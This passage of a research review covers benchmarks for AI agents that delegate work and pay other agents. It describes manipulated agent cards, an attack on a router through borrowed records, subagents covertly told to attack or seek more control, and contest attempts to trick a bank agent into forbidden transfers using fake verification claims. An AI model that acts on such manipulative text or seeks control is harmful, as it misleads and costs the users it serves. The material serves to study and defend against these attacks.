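The plan also lets the researchers change only the size of the directory. For each request they build directories of 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 cards, each containing the right card and all the cards from the smaller directories. If the delegator succeeds with 100 cards and fails with 500, the 400 added cards caused the failure, unless it came from random variation in the model. If each size used a fresh set of cards, the larger directory might happen to contain wrong cards that were more similar to the right one.

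Maldonado Cárdenas and colleagues gave the requests to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, both with every card in the directory and with a shortlist of at most ten. Their search method, SSR, compiled the shortlist by counting the words each card shared with the request, giving rare words more weight.

| Cards in directory | Correct, all cards shown | Correct, shortlist | Prompt length, all cards | Prompt length, shortlist |
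|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 771 tokens | 771 tokens |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 6,481 tokens | 769 tokens |
| 500 | 97.6% | 100% | 31,890 tokens | 767 tokens |
| 1,000 | 97.6% | 100% | 63,645 tokens | 767 tokens |

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads, and buyers usually pay by the token. With 1,000 cards, the shortlist cut the estimated cost of a choice from about one cent to about a hundredth of a cent, and the time from 2.6 seconds to 0.8. Accuracy differed by only six requests out of 250, which the researchers don't treat as evidence that shortlists lead to better choices.

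These results are close to perfect even for an old, small model, so the benchmark is too easy to distinguish between today's delegators. In Magentic Marketplace, by contrast, long search results led to losses. The difference is probably because GPT-4o mini only had to pick one card from a list here, without handling any offers.

The researchers also tested larger directories, with short passages of web text in place of agent cards. At 5,000 passages the full list came to about 448,000 tokens, and all 200 requests to the model failed. With a shortlist of up to 20, the system still found a relevant passage 88.5% of the time. That figure combines two success rates: SSR's shortlist included a relevant passage in 95.0% of cases, and the model then picked one in 93.2% of those, and

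0.950 × 0.932 = 0.885.

The same split is useful in a delegation test, because a better search engine can fix only the first kind of failure.

SSR-AgentBench has agent cards but no actual agents. The right answer is the card with the right description, so a delegator can score 100% by believing everything it reads, which would be a serious weakness in a real market.

### Why card text is untrusted

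A delegator reads a card in the same prompt as the user's instructions. The card's owner wrote it and wants the job. The delegator therefore has to weigh the card's claims and avoid treating anything in it as an instruction.

Cards can mislead even when owners are honest. Mittal points out that cards list skills but have no standard place for an agent's success rate, the evidence behind it or the date it was last checked. A reliable agent and an unreliable one can therefore publish the same card, and the unreliable one's owner may sincerely believe it. Mittal compares this to the used-car market in a famous economic argument about "lemons". If buyers can't tell good agents from bad, they trust all of them to an average degree. Owners who spend money on reliability then earn nothing extra for it, so some stop spending or leave, and the average gets worse. The argument is theoretical and has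 no experiment behind it, but it suggests one in which the tester adds a success rate and its source to some of the generated cards and sees whether delegators notice.

*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) gives direct evidence that wording affects choice. In its experiment, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B chose between tools that did exactly the same thing. Adding one assertive sentence to a tool's description made both models use it more than seven times as often as the other. Only the wording can explain the gap, though both models are old by now and tools are simpler than agents. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) reports that false labels about which company's model an agent runs on can also change which agents a delegator trusts.

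In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) tested whether nine language models could spot manipulated cards. They sorted the manipulations into ten types, some meant to influence the choice of agent, some to misrepresent its skills and some to get past automatic checks. They copied 60 harmless cards from live websites and made ten altered versions of each, one per type. They also had a model generate 260 manipulated cards from scratch.

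The weakest judge caught 25.8% of the manipulated cards written from scratch, and the strongest, GPT-5.5, caught 92.3%. GPT-5.5 also caught 97.0% of the altered real cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. Exaggerated claims were among the hardest for several judges to catch, perhaps because they resemble ordinary advertising. A judge can also catch more manipulated cards by flagging more cards overall. On a separate set of cards from live websites, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught every doubtful card but also flagged 45.7% of the harmless ones. A delegator that cautious would turn away almost half of the honest agents.

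These figures measure how well a model detects manipulation when told to look for it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues did not test how often a delegator simply told to get some letters translated would choose an agent with a manipulated card.

A tester can measure how a card's wording affects delegation by running the same trials twice and changing one card in between, as Bansal and colleagues did with restaurant descriptions. For example, a delegator might hire Kurrent Desk in 90 of 100 trials when its rival's card is accurate, but in only 60 of 100 after the tester adds exaggerated claims to that card. Kurrent Desk still succeeds 90% of the time and the rival 20%. If the delegator passes on whatever it receives, the user's chance of a good translation falls from 83% to 62%. Apart from chance variation, the new wording is the only possible cause.

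## How are stand-in agents given known levels of skill and honesty?

To score a delegator's choice, researchers must know how often each stand-in agent succeeds at each kind of task. They can get known success rates by measuring real models of different strengths, adding errors to a good model's work, playing back recorded answers, or writing a script that returns the right answer with a chosen probability. They set honesty separately, because a skilled agent can still overstate its skill or give advice that harms the user.

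### Real models of different strength

The simplest stand-ins are ordinary language models of different strengths. *LDP* (2026), which introduces a protocol for delegation between agents, uses three small open models with assigned quality levels of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.55. All three run on one Apple computer, so they cost nothing per call and no provider can change them between runs. *DecisionBench* (2026) has a pool of 11 models and lets the delegator see their pass rates.

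Real models make realistic mistakes, answer questions and do better work when they get a better brief. But the tester can't choose their skill and has to measure it over many runs. If an agent's true success rate is 50% and the tester tries it on 24 tasks, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the measured rate could easily be 40% or 60%.

Another difficulty is that a good result may be due to either the delegator or the agent it hired. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well models design AI experiments, deals with this by using the same executing agent throughout. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The 24 human experts who set the baseline worked through the same Coder, which wasn't told whether a person or a model was giving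 the instructions. The Coder can see the hidden test data, so one monitoring model reviews every request before it reaches the Coder and another reviews every report before it reaches the Researcher.

The main score is a ratio of computing times, so a score of 2 means the Researcher matched the best human expert's result in half the time. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Since everyone had the same Coder, the difference must come from how they designed the experiments and read the results. Jaffe and Sherburn note that the scores hold only for this Coder, and that a different one might change the ranking.

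The division of labour did not measurably hold Opus 4.8 back. It scored 0.84 when it worked through the Coder and 0.80 when it did everything itself. The difference is not statistically significant, but the uncertainty is too wide to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

Even a fixed model doesn't always produce the same work. The Coder can write slightly different programs from the same description, and training the same program twice can give different scores. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A delegator that hires real models needs to measure the variation and ignore smaller differences, as the experts did, because one well-translated page is weak evidence that the translator is good.

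### Errors added at a set rate

A tester can also start with one good model and spoil some of its work. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to do this. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's instructions so that the agent makes subtle mistakes. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged but intercepts its messages and uses a language model to replace some lines or sentences with wrong ones. The tester sets what share of messages to corrupt and how much of each one to change.

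Telling an agent to make mistakes doesn't guarantee a particular error rate. Some of the agents told to make subtle mistakes made none, and others gradually lost track of that task when their colleagues asked them to correct their work. The damage also depended on the model. AutoTransform lowered the average score by 11.4 points with GPT-3.5 and 18.2 with GPT-4o, while AutoInject lowered it by 12.1 and 11.3 points respectively. Both models are old, but a tester who weakens a newer model by prompting still has to measure how well it now performs.

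AutoInject controls how much of the text is wrong, which is different from how often the work fails. Across both methods, a faulty agent cost 22.6 points in programming and only 4.7 in translation, because one bad line can break a program while a translation with one bad sentence may still be usable. In a few settings, added errors even improved the final result. The tester therefore has to grade the corrupted work as well. Suppose a model passes the grader with probability *s*, the tester corrupts a share *m* of its answers, and corruption makes a passing answer fail with probability *d*. If corruption never repairs a failing answer, the new success rate is

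*s* × (1 − *m* × *d*).

Kurrent Desk, the invented translation agent from earlier, passes 90% of the time. To make the same model perform like its rival, which passes 20% of the time, the tester would have to corrupt about 78% of its answers if every corruption made an answer fail. If only half of the corruptions did, the model would still pass 45% of the time even with every answer corrupted.

With this method, both stand-ins write in the same style, so the delegator can't recognise the weaker one by its prose. But inserted errors may clash with the text around them in ways that natural errors don't, which could make them easier to catch.

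### Recorded answers played back

Recording models' answers in advance spreads the cost of running the models over many tests. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 391,645 results from 33 models, for about $2,800 in fees and 1,000 hours on graphics processors, and used them to test *routers*, programs that send each question to one of several models. Choosing whom to use is one of the decisions a delegator makes. Researchers can now test any number of routers on the recorded results at little extra cost.

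Playback works well when a job is a single question and answer. In longer jobs, each step depends on the earlier ones. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *TwinRouterBench* that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With three models and ten steps, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences to record. Their benchmark therefore has a recorded part, with 970 separate decision points, and a live part in which the models do the work.

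The two parts can give very different results for the same router. In the recorded part, a job counts as failed if the router sends any step to a weaker model than that step's label requires. One rule-based router failed 39 of 40 programming jobs by this standard. In the live part, it solved 73 of 100 programming jobs, only one fewer than Claude Opus 4.6 solved without a router. One likely reason for the gap is that a live agent can recover from a weak step, though the comparison is loose because the two parts used different jobs.

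Playback also can't test how well a delegator explains the job, because each recorded answer is a reply to one particular brief. If the assistant with the old German letters forgets to send the list of family names, playback returns the same translation as it would with the list. Recordings can still test whom a delegator chooses, but they go out of date. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels depend on the models and prices at the time.

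### Scripted agents with a chosen success rate

A script lets the tester set a stand-in agent's success rate exactly. For each job, the script draws a random number and returns a correct answer if the number falls below that rate, and a wrong one otherwise. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used two such agents, one correct 60% of the time and the other 50%. The model under test had to send 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either agent, and could see both agents' records so far. The test was repeated 30 times for each model.

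Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one agent within the first few questions and stay with it, and in many runs it was the worse one. A standard algorithm that gives a bonus to less-tested options mostly ended up with the better agent. The mistake is cheap here, since using the worse agent for all 50 questions loses only five correct answers on average:

50 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 5.

The two agents are also hard to tell apart. Even after 25 questions each, the better one would be tied or behind more than a quarter of the time. A delegator could therefore pick the wrong agent after a fair trial, but these models mostly stopped comparing the agents long before they had enough evidence to choose.

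Scripts also let a tester calculate the best decision at every point. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) has 324 scenarios in which a model works with an unreliable partner and decides three times whether to rely on it, check it, help it or take over. The prompt states the rules for the partner's behaviour and the cost of each action. Chu and Huang drew all the random outcomes in advance, so two models that make the same choices see the same results.

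GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice all three times in 314 of the 324 scenarios. The other six models often paid for checks that weren't worth the price. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test the partner, Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test 29 times. One test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. At least one recent model can therefore use information about reliability almost perfectly. But Chu and Huang gave their models the rules, while the models in Choi and colleagues' experiment had to discover which agent was better.

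The main fault of a simple script is that it fails at random. A real translator is more likely to fail on a faded page than on a clear one, so a sensible delegator checks the faded pages first. Doing so doesn't help when the script is equally likely to fail on any page. A script also needs believable wrong answers and can't discuss the job. A tester can partly fix these problems by recording a correct and a faulty answer to each task and having the script pick between them, with a lower chance of picking the correct one on harder tasks.

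### The skill table and routing regret

Whichever method the tester uses, the success rates go into the skill table. Here is a small one for three invented agents:

| Agent | Coding | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

*Routing regret* is the success rate of the best available agent for a task minus the success rate of the agent the delegator chose. A delegator that always hires B, the best on average, has a regret of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 on coding and 0 on translation. If the two kinds of task are equally common, its mean regret is 0.15. Hiring at random gives 0.25, while sending coding to A and translation to B gives 0.

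Regret depends on the mix of tasks. If 80% of the tasks are coding, always hiring B gives a regret of 0.24, while always hiring A gives 0.10. A tester should therefore report regret for each kind of task as well as the mean.

Regret depends on the true success rates, not on how a particular job turned out, so a delegator that sends a program to A has chosen well even if A fails. Regret is therefore less noisy than a count of finished jobs, but it is only as accurate as the table.

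The table has to contain real differences between agents, or a delegator can score well without making any real choice. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (Kumar and Saminathan, 2026) tested four routers on 290 tasks, and three of them picked the same strength of model nearly every time. A rule that always used the middle-strength model matched the leading router exactly on three benchmarks and came within 0.003 on the fourth. Before a test, the tester can calculate, for each agent, the regret of always hiring that agent. If any agent's regret is close to zero, the tester can't use the pool to tell whether a delegator matches agents to tasks.

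A table sorted by kind of task also hides differences between individual tasks. Li and colleagues looked at 410 questions that at most three of 20 small models answered correctly, so the choice of model mattered a lot. Two of the leading routers picked a model with the right answer only about a quarter of the time. Random choice would have succeeded at most 15% of the time, so the routers beat chance but still failed on most of these questions.

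### Does a separate score for each skill help?

A delegator normally can't see the skill table, but it may see an agent's past results, either as one overall score or as a separate score for each skill. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, compared the two kinds of score using public results from AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps. The results cover 14 agents, built from older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, on 168 tasks. They treated each task's main app as the skill it needed, which gave seven skills and an average of 24 runs per agent per skill.

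Different agents were best at the phone, payment and music apps. Sending every task to the agent with the best overall record gives a success rate of 48.8%, compared with 54.2% when each task goes to the agent with the best record in that app. AppWorld's graded score, which gives partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by 0.041.

Part of this gain may be luck. Xia and Wang calculated it from the same runs they used to pick the agents, so picking by separate scores could not do worse than picking by the overall score, and an agent with a few lucky runs in one app would raise the total. The gain was 0.06 to 0.09 when they split the tasks by difficulty, which left 9 to 12 runs per agent and app, and 0.01 on a harder set with about 48. Luck would also produce a larger gain with fewer runs, but Xia and Wang attribute the difference to how strongly the skills were correlated, which also varied.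 Picking the agents on half of the runs and scoring them on the other half would help separate the two explanations.

Their simulation gives clearer evidence because the true skills are known. It had 12 agents and four skills, split into two groups of related skills. When the agents were similar, one overall score was enough. When they differed a lot and had long records, separate scores for each skill worked well. With only one run per agent and skill, the separate scores were too noisy, and borrowing evidence from related skills cut routing regret from 0.176 to 0.107.

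### How a good record can mislead

Borrowing works by counting results in a related skill at a reduced weight. For two skills, the estimate is

(*n*₁ × *o*₁ + *β* × *n*₂ × *o*₂) / (*n*₁ + *β* × *n*₂),

where *n*₁ and *o*₁ are the number of runs and the success rate in the skill the task needs, *n*₂ and *o*₂ are the same for the related skill, and *β* is the reduced weight. Suppose an agent got one of two translations right and all of its 20 proofreading jobs. With *β* at 0.1, its estimated skill at translation is (1 + 2) / (2 + 2) = 0.75.

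If the agent has never translated anything, the estimate becomes 2 / 2 = 1, a perfect score. One successful proofreading job gives the same estimate as 20, since 0.1 / 0.1 is also 1. The weight *β* cancels out, so making it smaller does not change the estimate.

Xia and Wang used this weakness to attack a router on the AppWorld data. They added an agent with a perfect record in the notes app, no record in the phone app and no ability to do phone tasks. Honest agents' results in the two apps were strongly correlated, so using an agent's record in one app to estimate its skill in the other looked reasonable. The router gave the phone tasks to the new agent, and routing regret rose from 0 to 0.94. The agent's record was genuine, so verifying it would not have exposed the problem.

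Only one of the four defences tested brought regret back to 0. It blocks borrowing evidence from other skills for an agent with no runs in the skill the task needs. An attacker can get around it by failing one phone task, but then needs 64 successful runs in the notes app to win the phone work. After two or more failures, 64 successful runs were not enough.

The router in this attack follows a formula. A language model reading the same records might take the empty phone column into account, or it might give the perfect score just as much weight as the formula does. A tester can find out which by including a stand-in with a long record in one skill and none in another.

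### Stand-ins that overstate their quality

An agent can also attract work with a false claim. To simulate this, a tester gives each stand-in a true success rate in the skill table and a separate claimed rate on its agent card. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) did this with ten scripted agents whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven claimed roughly their true quality, and three overstated it by 0.35 to 0.45.

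Prakash compared three ways of choosing an agent over 100 tasks each. Picking the agent with the highest claim gave an average quality of 0.55, random choice gave 0.68, and picking by true quality gave 0.95. The poor result for claims follows almost directly from the design, because the highest claims all belonged to dishonest agents. When Prakash varied how many agents were dishonest, how much they exaggerated and how large the pool was, going by the claims was worse than random in only 10 of 36 set-ups, mostly those where at least 30% of the agents exaggerated by a medium or large amount. With fewer or smaller lies, going by the claims could still be better than choosing at random.

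Prakash ran a small check with real models, using Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and a second Haiku that claimed the highest quality but was limited to answers of one or two sentences. Over ten reasoning tasks, the limited Haiku averaged 8.90 out of 10. Sonnet, supposedly the best, averaged 9.30, the same as a random mix of the three. The check adds little because the scores hardly distinguished the stand-ins and Sonnet was also the judge.

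The simulation used a fixed rule of picking the highest number, with no language model making the choice. It shows how much a gullible delegator could lose. Measuring how gullible actual delegators are requires tests in which a model reads the cards.

### Risky advice and false labels

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* introduces TrustFork, the most detailed test of dishonest stand-ins. A delegator, called the orchestrator, has four subagents to help with a job such as installing software or cleaning up files. One subagent has a private instruction to ignore a danger, carry out an attack or seek more control, while the other three serve the user. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so every harmful change must be made by a subagent it authorised.

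The researchers also control what the orchestrator sees about each subagent. They can hide the subagent's identity or show a true or false label stating its model, its tier (a top model or a cheaper one), or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's model family. In one run, the user asked for more disk space, and the installed cleaning tool was rigged to delete every cache directory. The orchestrator gave the job to a subagent falsely labelled as a member of its own model family, and another subagent checked the tool only after the deletion.

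TrustFork has 1,890 tasks, and the researchers ran all of them on 16 systems, using eight orchestrator models, each in up to three software frameworks. Of the 30,240 attempts, 27,826 were valid. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the runs. On 96 runs that experts also rated, its agreement with them (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.72 and 0.74 on the three measures reported. This is good but far from perfect, so small differences between systems mean little.

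When one subagent gave risky advice and another contradicted it, the orchestrators still followed the risky advice in 72.0% of cases on average, with rates for individual systems ranging from 48.0% to 100%. Asking more subagents helped only partly. When the orchestrator consulted all four and one recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available 84.0% of the time but decided the outcome only 25.0% of the time.

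A tester who checks only the final state of the files can miss how badly an agent chose whom to believe. In the OpenCode framework, Kimi-K3 had the lowest score for actual harm, yet it acted on contradicted risky advice in 92.0% of cases.

Labels had a large effect too. The orchestrators obtained the risky subagent's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true, compared with 74.6% when the labels were reversed. Some of the increase may come from the models, because the group of models changed along with the label in the three comparisons that the paper describes in detail. TrustFork can change a label while keeping the model behind it the same, so a cleaner test would swap the labels within one unchanged group.

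The researchers tried three defences with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3, in all three frameworks. Hiding the labels helped most consistently, improving 20 of 24 measurements, although actual harm rose slightly in two frameworks. Requiring a check before any file change helped in two frameworks but worsened most measures in the third, where the orchestrator often received too few of the subagents' answers to check against. Proving that the labels were genuine increased actual harm in all three frameworks, from 17.6 to 24.1 on a 100-point scale in the worst case. A proven label correctly identifies the model, but that model may still be following a harmful instruction.

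## How are payments simulated, and what do spending tests find?

A tester can give a delegator simulated money tracked in the tester's own ledger, test money from a payment company or a blockchain's test network, or tiny sums of real money that go to sellers the tester controls. When researchers gave 12 models real money to buy data, the best models almost never made a payment error, but several others usually paid when a seller charged them a second time for the same data.

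### Three kinds of test money

A *simulated ledger*, like the one in Magentic Marketplace, records balances and transfers without moving real money. If the assistant with the old German letters starts with 100 credits and pays Kurrent Desk 80, the ledger shows 20 left and rejects a second payment of 80. The tester can reset it after every trial, run thousands of trials without paying any seller, and have stand-ins overcharge as often as the test requires. This is enough to test whether a delegator overpays or pays the wrong agent. But simulated payments work only as the tester programmed them, so they won't expose delays or faults the tester didn't think of.

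A payment company's test mode is closer to a real payment system. According to Stripe's *Testing use cases*, calls to the company's test environment return simulated payments and refunds, and no money passes through banks or card networks. Testers can use special card numbers to make a payment fail, and they can also stage a dispute. They can then see whether a delegator can operate the payment software and what it does when a card is declined. Stripe runs no identity checks in this mode and by default sends customers no receipts, so these tests don't cover everything.

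The equivalent for cryptocurrency is a test network, a separate blockchain whose coins are worth nothing. Coinbase's *What is a network?* explains that services called "faucets" hand out these coins to developers. A test network can reveal problems with wallets, signatures and slow confirmations, but not how sellers behave when they stand to earn something of value.

Small real payments go through the same system as any other purchase, and the tester can't undo them. If the tester owns the sellers' wallet, most of the money comes back. The sellers are still stand-ins, though, so their conduct isn't evidence of how independent sellers behave, such as those in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which collected the sellers' payments from public blockchains. A delegator's care with a tenth of a cent is also weak evidence of how it would spend $500.

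### Paying through x402

Many of these tests use x402, a payment protocol that Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It takes its name from status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers set aside long ago for paid pages. Suppose Kurrent Desk charges one cent to translate a trial page. Following the order in Coinbase's *How x402 Works*, the purchase goes like this:

1. The delegator asks Kurrent Desk's server to translate the page.
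2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the currency, the blockchain network and the wallet address to pay.
3. The delegator's wallet signs a payment of one cent to that address, and the delegator sends its request again with the signed payment attached.
4. The server checks the payment, usually through a *facilitator*, a service that deals with the blockchain on the seller's behalf.
5. The server translates the page.
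6. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain and waits for confirmation, a step known as settlement.
7. The server sends the delegator the translation and a record of the payment.

The facilitator never holds the money, as Cloudflare notes in its developer guide. It checks the buyer's signed payment and passes it on. Each signed payment contains a single-use random number and expires quickly. The sample payment in x402's version 2 specification is valid for 65 seconds.

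The delegator pays before it sees the translation, and no step checks the translation's quality. The specification also leaves budgets to the buyer's side, so a delegator with money in its wallet can keep paying until it decides to stop, unless the tester or user sets a limit.

*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) describes the gap between checking a payment and settling it as deliberate, because it speeds up small automated purchases, but also traces several kinds of fault to it. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, tested for such faults on private blockchains, a public test network and four live services. Some faults let a buyer receive a service without paying, and others left a buyer charged but without the service. A simulated ledger that completes every transfer in one step won't produce either outcome unless the tester adds it, for instance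 by having a stand-in take the money and return an error. The tester can then see whether the delegator pays again.

Even a test network may not match a live service. According to *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026), facilitators offer different features, so a purchase that works through one may fail through another.

To switch an x402 test from pretend to real money, the tester only has to change the network code and the currency's address, and supply a funded wallet. In the server's reply, "eip155:84532" identifies the test network Base Sepolia, and "eip155:8453" identifies Base itself, where coins have value. The change is small enough to make by accident. A delegator that reads the reply can tell which kind of money it is spending.

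### Proving that the user agreed

x402 moves money but doesn't prove that the user wanted the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, covers that part. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins.

AP2 uses *mandates*, signed digital documents that nobody can alter without detection. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys, and a Payment Mandate covers how it pays. Either can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, approving one particular order. A user who is present can approve the final order directly.

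A user who will be away must approve open mandates, which contain the conditions for a purchase and identify the agent. In one example from AP2's documentation, the user asks the agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. If the price falls to $95, the shop signs a description of the order, and the agent signs closed mandates tied to that description. The company that supplies the payment details checks the user's payment conditions before releasing those details, and the shop checks the order. Both checks must run in ordinary program code, without a language model. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also forbids the agent to use its open mandates for another order unless the previous one was rejected.

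A mandate is useful in a delegation test because it puts the user's limits in writing. If the assistant may spend 100 credits on the letters and tries to spend 120, a program can detect the error. But the same mandate would allow the assistant to hire either Kurrent Desk for 80 credits or its much worse rival for 20. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) makes a similar point about security: AP2's signatures don't guarantee that the information behind a purchase is trustworthy. The current version of AP2 doesn't cover agents passing their mandates to other agents, so a remote agent that hires its own helpers would need to get permission another way.

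### The Agent Money Benchmark

In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models a wallet and had them buy financial data. Each model did 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, some of which tried to cheat, and answered 76 research questions using live data. The purchases went through x402 on the Solana blockchain's main network, in USDC, a digital currency worth about a dollar per coin. The payments were therefore real, although the simulated sellers shared one wallet and most items cost a cent or less.

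On the payment tasks, a program compared the charges on the blockchain with the sellers' quotes, the data they delivered and the model's expense report. A model passed a task only if its answer, payments and report were all correct. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each passed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each passed 78. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model to run, passed 36. Each model did each task only once, and the 95% confidence interval for a score of 79 runs from 93% to 100%, so these results don't reliably rank the top five models.

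Of the 960 payment runs, 175 failed. In 110 of these, the main fault was that the model paid twice or paid more than the list price. When a seller quoted a price above its list price, the models paid it in 60 of 343 cases. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the model had already bought, they paid again in 52 of 108 cases.

That last figure, 48%, pools models that behaved very differently. Five of the 12 never paid twice for the same data, and the other seven made all 52 repeat payments. Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each received nine of these requests, and Opus refused them all while Sonnet paid them all. If every model received nine, the seven that paid twice did so about 83% of the time.

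Sonnet also passed all 27 tasks that mainly tested budgeting, but only 7 of the 26 that mainly tested resistance to cheating. Testing only whether a delegator stays within budget would miss this. The weakness is fairly easy to fix without a better model, because ordinary software can compare a quote with the list price and search past receipts for the same item. Chen and colleagues recommend these checks before every payment.

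The research questions tested what the models did with the data they bought. For one question, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Luna bought the same hourly price data for $0.0075 each. GLM scored 87 out of 100, while Luna scored zero because the prices it reported failed a required check. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 73.6, and passed 43 of the 76 questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro graded the answers and was also one of the 12 models tested, although the researchers reviewed every score by hand.

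The researchers work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway that connected all 12 models to the test. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the subject. It has published the results and examples, so others can check some of the findings.

### Two buyers and a repeat charge

In one published task, the model had to work out the combined value of three companies and the profit or loss on three bets about future events. It could spend up to $0.024 on data. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 had each made 12 purchases at $0.001 when a seller asked them to pay again for a company's filing sheet.

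| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First 12 purchases | $0.012 | $0.012 |
| Response to the repeat charge | Refused it | Paid it |
| Next payment for the sheet | $0.010 to another seller | $0.001 to the same seller |
| Total spent | $0.022 | $0.013 |
| Result | Passed | Failed |

The model that failed spent $0.009 less than the one that passed. Both models paid for the sheet a second time, and the paper doesn't explain why neither could use the copy it had already bought. The grade therefore measures whether a buyer follows the rule against paying the same seller twice for the same item, not how little it spends.

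The rule is still sensible, because a seller that gets away with a repeat charge may try again, and Sonnet paid every time. In this example, ten repeat charges cost as much as the other seller's sheet, so refusing would have saved money if the seller would otherwise have collected more than ten. For an isolated purchase, though, a user who cared only about cost would prefer Sonnet's choice. A test can allow for both views by reporting the amount overpaid separately from the number of dishonest charges the agent accepted.

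### How the benchmark counts waste

Chen and colleagues also estimate how much of a user's money each model wastes. They add the price of the data to the cost of running the model, then count part of that total as waste. A payment task that passes has no waste, and one that fails is all waste. On a research question, the wasted share is the share of points the answer missed, so an answer that scores 80 out of 100 counts as 20% wasted. For each half of the benchmark, the wasted share is

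*r* = total wasted cost / total cost.

The overall figure assumes that the user spends $100, half on payment tasks and half on research:

waste = 50 × *r*(payments) + 50 × *r*(research).

Claude Fable 5.2 had the lowest estimate. Its wasted shares were 2.7% and 39.2%, which gives

50 × 0.027 + 50 × 0.392 = $20.95, or about $21.

GPT-6 Luna had the highest figure, at $70.8. More than $19 of Fable's $21 was the cost of running the model on research answers that missed points, not money paid to dishonest sellers or for data. Fable's figure is therefore mostly an estimate of how much users pay for incomplete answers.

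The formula can also make a tiny overcharge look like a large loss. A payment task cost $0.436 on average with Sonnet 5.5. If a run at that cost fails because of a repeat charge of $0.001, the formula counts the whole $0.436, or 436 times the overcharge, as waste in a category labelled "money loss". Chen and colleagues acknowledge this effect, but a reader who sees only the totals could easily think that sellers had taken the money.

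The ranking also depends on the mix of work. Fable wasted a smaller share of its spending than Opus 5.5 on both payments and research, but when the researchers pooled each model's actual spending, Opus wasted less, at 20.2% against Fable's 24.4%. This is because both models wasted a far larger share on research, which made up about 59% of Fable's spending and 37% of Opus's, according to the published costs. A user choosing between them would do better to compare payments and research separately.

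### Asking to pay, getting permission and paying

If a delegator tries to pay the wrong agent and its wallet refuses, the user loses nothing, but the delegator has still made a mistake that a record of completed payments won't show. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) deals with this by separately recording whether a model requested a transfer, whether a checking program allowed it, whether the payment went through and whether the recipient was permitted.

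In a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, people tried to talk an AI bank agent into sending money where it shouldn't. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of their attempts against 14 models in a simulated bank. In one condition, the bank carried out any transfer the model requested. In the other, a program first checked the request against a written policy. The table covers the three policies that allowed some recipients and forbade others.

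| Event | Model alone | With the checking program |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts tested | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Model asked for a transfer | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| A payment went through | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Money reached a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

Counting every transfer request as a failure gives a 37% failure rate for models working alone, while counting only transfers to forbidden recipients gives 0.18%. The rates differ because one policy told the model to make documented transfers to an approved address, and nearly all the requests were for transfers to that address. A permitted payment can still be bad if a contestant tricked the model into making it.

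The 140 bad transfers came from only 24 of the 790 contest sessions, and a single session produced 67 of them. Most involved a fake message claiming that someone had already verified the recipient. Such claims did not affect the checking program because it used only the transfer and the policy.

The design nearly guarantees the zero in the last row, because a program that works properly won't approve a recipient who isn't on its list. The 25,370 other payments that still went through are more informative. But all the requests came from contestants, so the test can't measure how often the program would block honest customers. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the program, but has released the results so that others can recount them.

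A list of approved recipients is also less useful to a delegator whose job is to hire unfamiliar agents. Kurrent Desk wouldn't be on the assistant's list until someone added it. A spending cap or a check for repeat charges would still work, but neither shows whether a new agent is worth paying, so a delegation test should also record what the stand-in delivered and whether the delegator accepted it.

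### When should an agent pay for help?

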